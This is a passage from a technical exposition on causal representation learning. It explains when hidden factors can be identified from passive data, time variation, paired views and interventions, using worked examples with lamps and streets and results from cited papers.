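Another approach is to assume that each measurement depends on only a few factors. For example, an exam might have two questions that test only algebra and two that test only vocabulary. A 45-degree rotation would replace these skills with their sum and difference, and all four answers would then depend on both new skills. An analyst who knows that each question tests one skill can reject the rotation. Measurements that depend on a single factor are called anchor features.

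Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) note in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that earlier results often relied on anchor features. For factors with a limited number of values, they use a weaker condition, which is that no factor may affect all the measurements that another factor affects.

A linear example shows why this kind of condition matters. Suppose algebra z₁ affects questions 1, 2 and 3, while a second skill z₂ affects only question 3, whose score is z₁ + z₂. The list of questions for algebra then contains the list for the second skill. We can instead define a new skill w = z₁ + z₂, which algebra helps to produce and which alone determines the score on question 3. Both accounts give the same exam results, but algebra affects question 3 directly in the first and only through w in the second. Only the second account satisfies the condition, so an analyst who imposes it will choose that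 account even if the first is true.

Exam results can contradict the assumption about anchor features. If scores are linear in the skills and have independent errors, the covariances between the algebra questions (1 and 2) and the vocabulary questions (3 and 4) must satisfy

Cov(1, 3) · Cov(2, 4) = Cov(1, 4) · Cov(2, 3)

A clear difference between the two sides would mean that some question depends on more than its supposed skill, or that the errors are related. In photographs, the condition on lists can fail because the overall lighting affects every pixel, so its list of affected pixels contains every other factor's list.

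### Discrete factors

The impossibility theorem does not apply to factors with only a few possible values, because they have no density. Zhang and colleagues study factors that are either present or absent, such as a student's mastery of a skill. They prove that passive data can determine which factors affect which measurements, how often each combination of factors occurs, and the causal graph of the factors up to Markov equivalence.

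Students can have neither skill, only the first, only the second, or both, which makes four types. Zhang and colleagues first prove that the data determine the types, so the only remaining question is what each type represents. There are 24 ways to match the four types to the four descriptions. Eight of them differ only in the order of the two skills or in which state of each skill is called "present". The other 16 mix the skills together.

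One of these 16 matchings keeps the first skill but replaces the second with "has exactly one of the two skills". Suppose one question depends only on the first skill and another only on the second. After the change, the second question depends on both new factors, so the first factor's list of questions contains the second factor's list. The condition on lists excludes this matching and the other 15 that mix the skills. A further assumption, that scores are highest when a student has all the skills a question requires, determines which value means "present". The only remaining choice is which skill to name first.

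The theorem has several other requirements:

- Every combination of factors must occur with some positive probability.
- The factors must satisfy faithfulness.
- The measurements must be independent once we know the factors.
- There must be at least 2K + 1 measurements for K factors, with every factor affecting several of them.

Even then, the guarantee has exceptions for special parameter values, although these have probability zero.

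The analyst can use the independence requirement to detect that the factors are not really discrete. If mastery of algebra is a matter of degree, the stronger students among those classed as having mastered it will tend to do better on all the algebra questions. Scores on different algebra questions will then stay correlated within that group, which contradicts the model. The analyst could add more factors to account for this correlation, but each one raises the minimum number of questions by two. Zhang and colleagues report that the factors they recovered from educational tests and synthetic images closely matched known concepts. This is a useful check because it uses knowledge from outside the passive data.

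## What side information, time and paired views add

The photographs of the desk lamp fit infinitely many sets of factors, because position and brightness have the same joint distribution as the rotated coordinates a and b. Extra information about each photograph, such as the time it was taken or a second photograph of the same lamp, can distinguish the true factors from the alternatives.

### Factors that vary over time

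Suppose a camera records the hour of each photograph, and the lamp's position and brightness vary more at some hours than at others. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that such variation can identify the factors even when the mixing is nonlinear. Their method, time-contrastive learning, has four steps:

1. Cut the recording into segments, such as hours.
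2. Label each observation with its segment.
3. Train a neural network to predict the segment from the observation, with a linear classifier as its last layer.
4. Discard the classifier and apply linear ICA to the features that the network passed to it.

With unlimited data, the classifier learns how much more likely an observation is in one segment than in another. The mixing function scales both likelihoods by the same amount, which cancels from their ratio. If the factors are independent within each segment, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per factor.

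For example, let both factors be Gaussian with mean 0 and these variances:

| Hour | Variance of position z₁ | Variance of brightness z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

Comparing hour 2 with hour 1 gives

log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = (3/8) z₁² − log 2

Comparing hour 3 with hour 1 gives the same expression with z₂ in place of z₁. The network therefore has to compute the square of each factor, although nobody has measured either one. In general it computes mixtures of the squares, which linear ICA can separate because the squares are independent and not Gaussian. The images contain the signs that squaring removes, but Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that extracting them may be very difficult in practice.

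As with Kivva and colleagues' clusters, the variances have to change in sufficiently different ways. But two hours are not enough here. Suppose the variances are 1 and 1 in one hour and 4 and 9 in the other. The comparison then reveals only a weighted sum of z₁² and z₂². A transformation can slide every point along an ellipse on which this sum is constant, at speeds that preserve both distributions, and the result is a new pair of independent factors that mixes the old ones. (Two clusters can be enough for Kivva and colleagues because their piecewise-linear decoders rule out such curved transformations.)

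In simulations with 20 factors, the classifier predicted the segment better than chance. Its accuracy fell as the mixing network gained layers.

### From time to any auxiliary variable

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extend the idea to any auxiliary variable u that someone records with each observation, such as a class label, a time or an earlier observation. Their method, the identifiable variational autoencoder or iVAE, trains like an ordinary variational autoencoder, except that the assumed distribution of the factors depends on u. The factors must be independent given u, and each must have a density of the form

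p(zᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ) · exp[λᵢ₁(u)·Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)·Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)]

The functions T are called statistics, and u changes the distribution through the numbers λ. A Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both depend on u has two statistics, z and z².

Comparing one value of u with a baseline value gives one linear equation in the statistics, as in the lamp example. With n factors and k statistics each, there are nk unknowns, so the theorem requires nk equations and a baseline. *Causal Representation Learning* (Magliacane, 2026) states the condition as nk + 1 distinct values of u whose differences in λ form an invertible matrix. Ten factors with changing means and variances need 21 values. A yes-or-no label has only two values, which is enough for a single factor with one statistic. Combining the label with a record of which of two sites the data came from gives four values.

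Under some further conditions, iVAE recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each factor's scale. These conditions exclude Gaussian factors whose means alone change between classes. Suppose position and brightness are independent Gaussians with variance 1 within each of three classes, and their means are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two coordinates with means (0, 0), (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12). These are also independent within each class and have variance 1, so both descriptions fit the data equally well.

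Factors that cause one another create a worse problem. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that iVAE's assumed distribution can't represent dependence between factors once u is known. In the street example, cloud cover and lamp brightness remain dependent within each hour, but their noise terms U₁ and U₂ are independent. If the variances of the noise terms change enough from hour to hour, iVAE will fit the photographs perfectly with U₁ and U₂ as its factors. The analyst then gets only the part of the brightness that the clouds don't explain, and can't detect this from how well the model fits.

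Time can help here if the lamps respond with a delay. Cloud cover and brightness may then be independent given their values in the previous frame, so the previous state can serve as u. In *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry*, Ren, Wang and Huang (2026) extend time-based identification to hidden events that can happen at any moment, such as neurons firing.

On synthetic data, Khemakhem and colleagues found that iVAE came close to the true joint distribution of factors and observations, while an ordinary autoencoder did not. But *I Don't Need u* (2021) notes that the guarantee requires infinite data, a decoder that can represent any function, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of the factors given an image, and an optimiser that finds the global best fit. Real training runs can at best approximate these conditions.

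### Pairs that share some factors

Suppose there is no clock, but the photographs come in pairs. Between the two photographs, someone moves the lamp one unit to the right and leaves its brightness alone. In the original coordinates only z₁ changes, but a and b both change by 0.71. An encoder that must give both photographs the same value in one coordinate therefore can't use a and b. This requirement also excludes the curved transformations in the impossibility theorem, because each of their coordinates responds to every factor.

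Magliacane summarises a theorem of this kind from *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, a 2020 paper by Locatello and others. The analyst must know how many factors stayed the same in a pair, but need not know which ones. The mixing function must be smooth and invertible. For every factor, two randomly drawn pairs must also have a positive chance of having that factor as the only one unchanged in both. Under these conditions, all the factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

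A lamp that also varies in colour illustrates the last condition. If each pair changes just one factor, colour is the only factor unchanged in both a pair that changes position and a pair that changes brightness, so comparing the two pairs singles it out. Other combinations single out position and brightness in the same way. But if a single knob always changes position and brightness together, no two pairs can single out either of them. Rotating these two coordinates would leave both fixed in the same pairs as before and change both in the others, so the pairs cannot rule out the rotated solution.

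Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) note in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that this earlier work assumes the factors don't cause one another. When clouds thicken over the street, cloud cover and brightness both change, but only one noise term does. A method that minimizes the number of changed coordinates will therefore select the noise terms, as iVAE did.

### Augmented views

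Many image models learn from pairs of images that a program makes by cropping or recolouring a photograph. In contrastive learning, the network is given one image from a pair and has to pick out the other from among versions of different photographs. It can do this best with features that the editing leaves unchanged and that differ between photographs.

Magliacane describes a 2021 theorem by von Kügelgen and others about such pairs. The theorem divides the factors into content, which the editing preserves, and style, which the editing changes. The factors may affect one another. With unlimited data, contrastive learning produces a representation that contains all the information about content and none about style, but it does not separate the individual content factors.

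The reason is that any remixing of unchanged factors is also unchanged. Suppose the content shared by two versions of an animal photograph is the animal's leg length and body length. The sum and difference of these lengths are also the same in both versions, so no number of such pairs can show whether the original factors were the lengths or their sum and difference. The pairs in the previous theorem avoid this problem because different pairs leave different factors unchanged.

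Style is harder to recover. Let c be the body length and s the brightness. The sum s + c changes exactly when s does, so we cannot use the pairs to distinguish it from s. Yao, Rancati and colleagues prove in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that the changing factors are not identifiable in general. They are identifiable as a block if they are independent of the unchanged ones and the encoder loses no information.

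The choice of edits determines what counts as content. If a program recolours the digits in Colored MNIST at random, contrastive learning will discard colour and keep shape, which is right for that dataset. The same edits would remove the causal feature in MCOLOR, where colour determines the label. If the edits to photographs of cows never replace the pasture, the pasture ends up in the content block with the cow.

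### Several sensors

Different instruments can also provide views of the same scene. Suppose three sensors observe a lamp in a room:

| Sensor | Factors that affect its readings |
|---|---|
| Camera | Lamp position, lamp power |
| Heat sensor | Lamp power, room temperature |
| Microphone array | Lamp position, traffic noise |

Lamp power is the only factor that affects both the camera and the heat sensor, so a feature that an analyst can compute from either one must be a function of lamp power. The same argument identifies lamp position from the camera and the microphones. It does not identify room temperature or traffic noise, because each affects only one sensor.

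Yao and colleagues' theorem covers this case. It shows that every shared block can be recovered separately from the rest, even if each sensor has its own unknown mixing function. If two sensors share several factors, they stay mixed within their block unless another combination of sensors separates them. The analyst has to know beforehand which sensors share factors and how many they share. The shared factors also have to take the same values in both readings. If the heat sensor lags the camera by a minute and somebody dims the lamp in that time, the two readings reflect different values of lamp power.

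### Counterfactual pairs

Brehmer and colleagues extend the paired approach to factors that cause one another. Each pair shows a system before and after a perfect intervention on one randomly chosen factor, or on none. Nobody records which factor it was. The pairs are counterfactual because all the other factors keep their noise terms.

In the street example, suppose that U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0.5 before the intervention. Here are two possible interventions:

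| | Clouds V₁ | Lamps V₂ | U₁ = V₁ | U₂ = V₂ − V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clouds set to 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lamps set to 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each intervention changes only one of the last two columns, so the noise terms still look better if we count changes. But a perfect intervention on the lamps draws their new brightness independently of the clouds. If it sets the lamps to 3 when V₁ is 0, the value in the last column becomes 3 instead of 2. The new value therefore depends on the clouds. A model with U₁ and U₂ as its causal factors can't explain this dependence, because a perfect intervention on U₂ would produce a value independent of U₁.

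The general proof compares the true model with any rival that gives the same distribution of pairs:

1. Match the interventions. With n factors, the n old values and one new value determine the whole pair. The pairs for each target therefore lie on their own thin surface in the space of all pairs. The rival must have the same surfaces, so its interventions correspond one to one with the true ones.
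2. Match the factors. In both models, the factor that receives the intervention gets a new value independent of the old state. It follows that each factor in the rival model depends on only one true factor.
3. Match the arrows. Intervening and then translating into the rival's factors must give the same result as translating and then intervening. This forces the two graphs and their equations to agree.

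The pairs therefore identify both the factors and the causal graph, not just its Markov equivalence class, up to the factors' names and scales.

Brehmer and colleagues' theorem requires real-valued factors, a smooth and invertible mixing function, and equations from which one can work out each noise term. Every factor must also have some chance of receiving a perfect intervention that gives it a random value. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes perfect interventions, which can still give their target a random value, from hard interventions, which set it to a constant.

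Imperfect interventions would not be enough for this argument. If an engineer changes the lamps so that V₂ = V₁ + U₂′, where U₂′ is a new noise term, the lamps still respond to the clouds. The intervention has only replaced the noise U₂ with an independent value, so the model without an arrow fits as well as the true one.

Brehmer and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data. They compared their method with a similar one that assumes independent factors:

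| Dataset | Method | Disentanglement (1 is best) | Accuracy in finding the target | Errors in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | Causal | 0.99 | 96% | 0 |
| Two factors | Independent | 0.35 | 96% | 1 |
| Rendered objects | Causal | 0.99 | 98% | 0 |
| Rendered objects | Independent | 0.82 | 98% | 1.67 |
| Robot arm and lights | Causal | 0.97 | 100% | 0 |
| Robot arm and lights | Independent | 0.34 | 100% | 5 |

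The method that assumes independence finds the target of an intervention just as accurately but gets the factors and the graph wrong. We would expect this if it had learned something close to the noise terms.

The robot-arm dataset consists of simulated camera images of lights that respond to touch and to one another. The causal method worked when the lights varied continuously in brightness but had trouble when they could only be in separate states, such as on and off. In another simulation, it was reliable up to about ten factors. An earlier version that searched for the graph explicitly sometimes got stuck on a wrong one, because learning either the graph or the factors requires the other.

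### Whether real frames hold the noise fixed

A simulator can hold the noise fixed exactly by saving its state and rerunning the same moment with one change, which a camera filming the real world can't do. Brehmer and colleagues hope their setting might approximate video of a person or robot interacting with objects, but they think real sequences are unlikely to match it exactly. They leave open whether the approximation is good enough to be useful.

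How well the approximation holds probably depends on the scene. It should be good for two photographs of a desk taken seconds apart, but on a busy street, cars and pedestrians move between frames whatever the experimenter does. If a scene has ten factors and each noise term independently has a 5% chance of changing between frames, an intervention on one factor leaves the other nine noise terms unchanged in only about 63% of pairs (0.95⁹).

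A shorter gap between frames doesn't always help, because effects take time to appear. If the street lamps need a minute to respond to the clouds, a frame taken after ten seconds will miss the causal link, while one taken after two minutes will include it but the traffic will have changed too. Yao and colleagues remark that such sequences are neither counterfactual, because the other variables keep changing, nor ordinary interventional data, because the noise is not drawn afresh.

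### Time series with known targets

One response is to model the changes over time rather than assume there are none. CITRIS, a 2022 method by Lippe and others, learns from a sequence of images and a record of which factors received an intervention at each step. Magliacane, one of its developers, illustrates it with the video game Pong, where an intervention moves the ball to a random place while the paddles continue to move as usual. The record identifies the ball as the target but does not include its new position.

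CITRIS assumes that the state at one step affects only the next step. Given the previous state, each factor then depends on whether it was intervened on, but not on whether other factors were. The method searches for a representation with a separate part for each factor, where each part can be predicted from the previous state and that factor's intervention record alone. Interventions can be imperfect, and the factors need not follow any particular family of distributions.

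Whether one factor is a target must not determine whether another is. If the ball and the left paddle are always targets together, or if one is a target exactly when the other isn't, we can't tell them apart from the record. A factor that never receives an intervention also fails this condition. Under this condition, four combinations of targets can distinguish up to seven factors, and eleven can distinguish up to 1,023. The number of combinations needed grows logarithmically with the number of factors, as in Eberhardt and colleagues' designs for measured variables.

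A factor can have several dimensions, such as an object's three coordinates. If interventions affect only one of them, CITRIS is guaranteed to identify only the part of the factor that varies with the interventions. Because the target of each intervention is known, the method also determines which part of the representation belongs to which factor.

A causal effect looks instantaneous if it takes less time than the gap between frames. CITRIS then no longer separates the factors involved, and imperfect interventions are not enough in general. A later version, iCITRIS, needs interventions that cut a factor off from its causes within the same frame, though the factor can still depend on causes in the previous frame. It has to learn the factors and the causal graph together.

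### Actions with unknown targets

A robot usually has a record of its motor commands but not of which factors they affected. BISCUIT, a 2023 method also by Lippe and others, uses the command records. It assumes that each factor behaves in one of two ways at each step, depending on whether the action affects it. An action can affect different factors depending on the previous state. For example, the same arm movement may push a box when it is near but not when it is far away.

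This assumption resolves the Gaussian case that defeats iVAE. Suppose touching the lamp's slider raises mean position from 0 to 3, touching its dimmer raises mean brightness from 0 to 3, and all variances stay at 1. The means are as follows:

| Touched | Position | Brightness | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slider | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Dimmer | 0 | 3 | −2.12 | 2.12 |
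| Both | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.24 |

Position and brightness have two means each, but the rotated coordinates a and b have three each. Each factor can have only two means, so a and b can't be the factors.

BISCUIT identifies the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. It requires enough different kinds of interaction, a distinct pattern of interactions for each factor, and effects that vary enough over time or between interactions. If the robot always moves two objects together, BISCUIT cannot separate them. It also assumes that an interaction is either present or absent, which fails for many ordinary actions, since pushing a box gently and pushing it hard have different effects. BISCUIT's tests used two simulators, one with a three-fingered robot and nine motor angles, and the other with a kitchen in which each action was a click somewhere in the image.

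Another method, DMSVAE, relies on sparse connections between the factors or between the actions and the factors. For example, if one action affects position and brightness and another affects brightness and colour, the two actions share only brightness. Magliacane notes that the method can work without known targets, and even without any actions if the connections over time are sparse in the right way. However, it assumes a particular family of distributions, and training it on images may be difficult.

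### One principle behind many results

The settings in this section seem to need quite different causal assumptions. Yao and colleagues argue that much of the work is done by a simpler principle, and derive 30 existing identification results from it. In their account, a method needs two things:

- The representation must keep the information about the factors that the analyst wants to recover.
- Some property of those factors must stay the same across a known group of observations, and must stop being the same if other factors get mixed in.

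The property that stays the same between observations can be the factors' exact values, as in augmented views. It can also be their distribution, as when an intervention on one factor leaves the distribution of others unchanged across two datasets. The change between observations does not have to be causal.

They tested this with a deliberately nonsensical change called a "nintervention". Three factors form a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃. The change gives z₂ a new distribution independent of z₁, but z₃ still responds to the old value of z₂. No real intervention could do this, because changing z₂ should affect z₃. The distributions of z₁ and z₃ stay the same, so a method that looks for unchanged distributions should recover those two factors. As predicted, the learned representation explained about 86% of the variance in z₁ and 87% in z₃, but only 7% in z₂. The experiment was small, with linear equations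 and Gaussian noise, but it shows that this kind of method doesn't need a real intervention to find factors.

The principle can also help with real data. Yao and colleagues used videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affected grooming. They trained a classifier to recognise grooming and penalised differences in its error between videos. In one version of the test, the bias in the estimated effect fell from 100% of the true effect to 20%. Too strong a penalty made the results worse because the classifier lost useful information. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly find that the benefit of a causal constraint depends strongly on the task it is paired with, such as reconstructing images or filling in missing parts.

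Like stable features, unchanged factors need not be causes of anything. Yao and colleagues say that finding the arrows between factors requires additional causal assumptions. Brehmer and colleagues, for example, rely on the interventions in their theorem being real, because they infer the graph from how an intervention on one factor changes the others.

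## What interventions on hidden factors add

Many experiments can't produce counterfactual pairs. Sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so a biologist can compare treated cells with untreated ones but can't observe the same cell under both conditions. She gets a separate dataset for each treatment. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) consider such unpaired data more realistic in biology than pairs. How many datasets she needs to identify the hidden factors depends on the mixing function, how the factors affect one another and the kind of intervention.

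### Several datasets and one mixing function

In this setting, the hidden factors follow a structural causal model, and the same mixing function turns them into observations in every dataset. The datasets differ because each experiment intervenes on one or more factors, and nobody records which ones. Most of the theorems also require a dataset collected without interventions.

In Squires and colleagues' example, the factors describe the internal state of a cell, such as its protein concentrations, and each dataset comes from cells exposed to a different small molecule. Their theory assumes that each molecule changes only one mechanism. They don't expect this of every molecule, but suggest that researchers could select the ones with specific effects.

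For a smaller example, we can return to the photographs of the street, where the lamps shine more brightly under heavy cloud:

V₁ = U₁ (cloud cover), V₂ = V₁ + U₂ (lamp brightness)

Let U₁ and U₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the street is a film set, so technicians can control both factors. They take three large sets of photographs:

- **Ordinary:** both equations apply.
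- **Cloud machine:** V₁ has variance ¼ instead of 1, and the lamps respond to the clouds as usual.
- **Control panel:** V₂ is random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and doesn't depend on the clouds.

The analyst receives the photographs and knows only which set is the ordinary one.

### Recovery up to order and rescaling

von Kügelgen and colleagues count a solution as correct if it matches the truth in two respects. Each recovered factor must be a smooth, invertible function of one true factor, and the arrows between the recovered factors must be the same as those between the true ones. The order of the factors and the scale of each one stay open.

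They also prove that interventional data can't do better. Suppose brightness in a rival model is L = 2V₂. When the control panel draws V₂ with variance 1, L has variance 4 in the rival model. Both descriptions are perfect interventions on a single factor, and both give the same photographs. The same is true of any other intervention and any other invertible scale, so no further experiment can distinguish the two models.

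The noise terms U₁ and U₂ are not rescaled versions of V₁ and V₂. The control-panel photographs rule out U₁ and U₂ as the factors for the same reason that counterfactual pairs do.

Because the scale is arbitrary, the analyst can't predict in familiar units what an intervention will do, but she can measure how strongly one factor affects another. To measure this, von Kügelgen and colleagues compare the true joint distribution with the one that would result if the lamps responded to an independent copy of the cloud cover. In the street example, the difference is half a bit, whatever scale she uses for brightness.

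### Linear models need one intervention per factor

Squires and colleagues assume that both the mixing and the causal equations are linear. On the film set, the analyst can then proceed by comparing how likely a photograph x is in different datasets. As in time-contrastive learning, the effect of the mixing function cancels. The cloud-machine photographs (p₁) and the ordinary ones (p₀) give

log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) = log 2 − (3/2)V₁²

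This expression varies in only one direction, which tells the analyst that the target of this intervention has no causes among the factors. It also reveals V₁, up to scale and sign. The control-panel photographs (p₂) give

log p₂(x) − log p₀(x) = ½V₁² − V₁V₂

This varies in two directions, so the target has at least one cause. To find the target itself, the analyst looks in the control-panel photographs for a weighted sum of the factors that is uncorrelated with V₁. Only V₂ qualifies, because the panel sets it independently of the clouds. (In the ordinary photographs, the same search would return the noise term U₂.) V₁ and V₂ are correlated in the ordinary photographs, so an arrow connects them, and it must start at the clouds because they have no causes.

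With more factors, the analyst repeats these steps. She first finds the factors without causes, then sets them aside and looks for datasets that vary in only one new direction. Squires and colleagues prove that passive data and one perfect intervention on each of d factors are always enough. The analyst doesn't need to know the number of factors beforehand, and every factor may affect every measurement.

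In the worst case, d interventions are also necessary, whereas d − 1 would be enough for measured variables. Suppose the technicians have only the cloud machine. A model with U₁ and U₂ as its factors and no arrow between them then fits both datasets, since the machine changes the variance of U₁ and doesn't affect U₂. If the technicians have only the control panel, the analyst can still work out that the lamps have a cause, but Squires and colleagues report preliminary calculations suggesting that she can't recover the factors.

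In simulations with five factors and ten measurements, the researchers' errors fell steadily as the sample size rose from 2,500 to 250,000. They also worked with 90,000 lung cancer cells carrying various mutations of the gene KRAS. For a realistic test with a known answer, they fitted a model to ten of the mutations and generated artificial data from it. They recovered this model from 1 million to 100 million samples, using so many because the fitted effects were weak. That is far more than the number of real cells, so the test doesn't show that the factors found in those cells are the true ones.

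### What the range of a factor reveals

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows more complicated mixing, where each measurement can be a polynomial in the factors, such as 3V₁² + V₁V₂. In its simplest theorem, each experiment holds one factor at a constant value.

First, the analyst fits an encoder and a polynomial decoder that together reconstruct the data exactly. If her decoder has the same degree as the true one, each recovered factor must be a weighted sum of the true factors plus a constant. For example, if there is one factor z and both decoders are quadratic, the learned decoder uses the recovered factor ẑ and its square. If ẑ contained a z² term, its square would contain z⁴, but the true decoder has no power of z above z². So ẑ must be linear in z.

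Second, she uses the experiments. On the film set, a recovered factor now has the form

ẑ = a·V₁ + e·V₂ + b

Suppose the technicians hold the lamps at V₂ = 3 while the clouds vary. The analyst requires one recovered factor, ẑ, to be constant in these photographs. If a were not zero, ẑ would change with the clouds, so a is zero and ẑ is the lamps' brightness up to scale and zero point.

This argument assumes nothing about the distribution of the factors or the arrows between them, and it even allows causal loops. It only requires that the other factors vary in every direction while one stays constant. The photographs don't have to come from an experiment, and Ahuja and colleagues note that selecting passively collected images with the same background colour would work equally well. The argument identifies the factors but not the arrows between them. If the datasets come from interventions,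 the analyst can then look for the arrows with the methods for measured variables.

Some imperfect interventions also work because they change the range of values a factor can take. Suppose that V₁ and U₂ both lie between 0 and 1. Brightness then lies between V₁ and V₁ + 1, so the possible pairs of cloud cover and brightness form a slanted parallelogram when plotted. Now suppose that a new panel allows any brightness from 0 to 2 under any sky, although bright lamps are still more common under heavy cloud. Brightness still depends on the clouds, but the possible pairs now fill a rectangle. Mixing the two factors would tilt this rectangle, so the analyst can look for recovered factors whose plot is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. If an intervention makes its target's range independent of only some of the other factors, some mixing can remain.

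Gaussian factors can take any value in every dataset, so their range gives no information. Even when the range is limited, estimating its edges requires extreme values, which may be rare in the data.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the version with constant values on simulated polynomial data. They used correlation to score how well the recovered factors matched the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Reconstruction alone scored 60–80, and adding one constant-value experiment per factor raised the score to 95–100. For ten factors and cubic polynomials, the theorem requires at least 286 measurements unless the polynomials are sparse, but the tests scored 97 or more with 200.

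Images of two balls were harder, because the mixing function isn't a polynomial. For such functions, Ahuja and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, and only if the experimenter holds each factor at many different values in turn:

| Constant values per factor | Independent factors | Linear causal model | Nonlinear causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 43 | 35 |
| 3 | 72 | 74 | 65 |
| 5 | 88 | 84 | 77 |
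| 9 | 88 | 85 | 81 |

The scores hardly improve after five values, so at least part of the remaining error probably has another source than a shortage of experiments.

### Unrestricted mixing with two factors

von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any smooth, invertible mixing function and any loop-free causal equations. For two factors, they prove that passive data and one perfect intervention on each are enough, provided that the distributions before and after the interventions are not finely tuned to each other.

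The proof starts with a rival model that has factors R₁ and R₂ and fits all three datasets. Suppose first that, in this model, the cloud-machine photographs come from an intervention on R₁ and the control-panel photographs come from one on R₂.

1. Compare the cloud-machine photographs with the ordinary ones. The ratio of their probabilities depends only on V₁ in the true model and only on R₁ in the rival. If the ratio keeps changing as V₁ changes, V₁ must be a function of R₁ alone.
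2. Turn to the control-panel photographs. Here V₂ has the same distribution whatever V₁ is, and R₂ has the same distribution whatever R₁ is. For each value of R₁, the map from R₂ to V₂ must therefore turn one fixed distribution into another. A smooth, invertible map can do this in only two ways, one increasing and one decreasing. It can't jump between them as R₁ varies, so V₂ is a function of R₂ alone.
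3. Under faithfulness, the rival must also have the right arrow, since it would otherwise imply the wrong dependence between the factors.

The rival model might instead swap the targets, so that the control panel acts on the cause and the cloud machine on the effect. Ruling this out requires the assumption about fine-tuning. In the swapped model, ½V₁² − V₁V₂ depends only on the cause. Intervening on the effect can't change the distribution of the cause, so this quantity should have the same distribution in the cloud-machine photographs as in the ordinary ones. But its average is −½ in the ordinary photographs and −⅛ in the cloud-machine ones, which rules out the swapped model. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that such a difference will exist unless the distributions happen to match exactly.

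In the simulations with two factors, the model with the right causal arrow and intervention targets usually fitted new data best, and it was the only one that recovered the factors. An analyst could therefore try every combination of arrow and targets and keep the one that fits best. Goodness of fit couldn't have identified the right model from passive data alone.

### More than two factors

For any number of factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues require two different perfect interventions on each one. Suppose the control panel draws brightness with mean 0 in one dataset and mean 1 in another, both with variance 1. Comparing the second with the first gives

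log p(x | mean 1) − log p(x | mean 0) = V₂ − ½

The lamps' usual response to the clouds appears in neither dataset, so it can't affect the comparison. The analyst can therefore identify one factor directly from each pair of datasets, without any passive data. Comparing a single intervention with passive data instead gives a mixture of the target and its causes, as in ½V₁² − V₁V₂.

This theorem gives a sufficient number of interventions, which may be more than necessary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues approximately recovered the factors in a small test with three factors, a known causal order and only one intervention per factor. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) also lists a 2023 result by Buchholz and others that requires only one perfect intervention per factor for unrestricted mixing if the causal equations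 are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

The two-intervention theorem assumes that the analyst knows which datasets have the same target. She might know this if an experimenter ran the same apparatus at two settings. But Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that this is a strong assumption, because knowing which single-factor interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, apart from the factors' names.

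Varıcı and colleagues prove that the analyst can do without this knowledge if she also has passive data. Their method tries every way of pairing the datasets. For each one, it looks for factors that meet two conditions:

- The two datasets in a pair differ in only one factor's distribution.
- Comparing either of them with the passive data gives the same list of direct causes for that factor, and no two factors cause each other.

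A wrong pairing never meets both conditions. However, eight factors allow 40,320 pairings, and each requires a separate search for the factors.

Their method works with scores, which are the slopes of the log probability, and an analyst has to estimate these from data. The tests gave the method the right pairing and compared exact scores with estimated ones:

| Factors | Scores | Relative error in the factors | Wrong arrows | Average number of true arrows |
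|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Exact | 0.03–0.04 | 0.02–0.12 | 5 |
| 5 | Estimated | 0.86–1.19 | 4.4–5.1 | 5 |
| 8 | Exact | 0.16–0.24 | 1.5–1.6 | 14 |
| 8 | Estimated | 0.69–0.81 | 10.5–11.9 | 14 |

A method that returned zero for every factor would have a relative error of 1, so the results with estimated scores are close to useless. The tests used only 100 to 300 samples per graph, and better estimates would help. But the guarantee is for perfect scores, and the method seems very sensitive to estimation errors.

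### What imperfect interventions leave open

Suppose the lamps on the film set attract moths. Let M be the number of moths, measured from its average:

M = V₂ + U₃

The graph is a chain, clouds → lamps → moths. Now define a false brightness F = V₂ + V₁. In terms of F, the equations are

F = 2V₁ + U₂, M = F − V₁ + U₃

The second model has an extra arrow from the clouds to the moths, yet it gives the same photographs. Imperfect interventions may not distinguish the two models. If a technician halves the lamps' response to the clouds, V₂ becomes ½V₁ + U₂ in the first model and F becomes 1½V₁ + U₂ in the second. If something halves the moths' response to the lamps, M becomes ½V₂ + U₃ in the first model and ½F − ½V₁ + U₃ in the second. Both changes are imperfect interventions on one factor in either model, because only one equation changes.

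A perfect intervention on the lamps would settle the matter. It makes V₂ independent of the clouds, while F continues to depend on them.

Squires and colleagues prove that, in linear models, one imperfect intervention per factor is enough to learn which factors affect which others, but not whether each effect is direct. The interventions must change how strongly a factor responds to its causes. If they change only its noise, the data can't rule out that the noise terms are themselves the factors.

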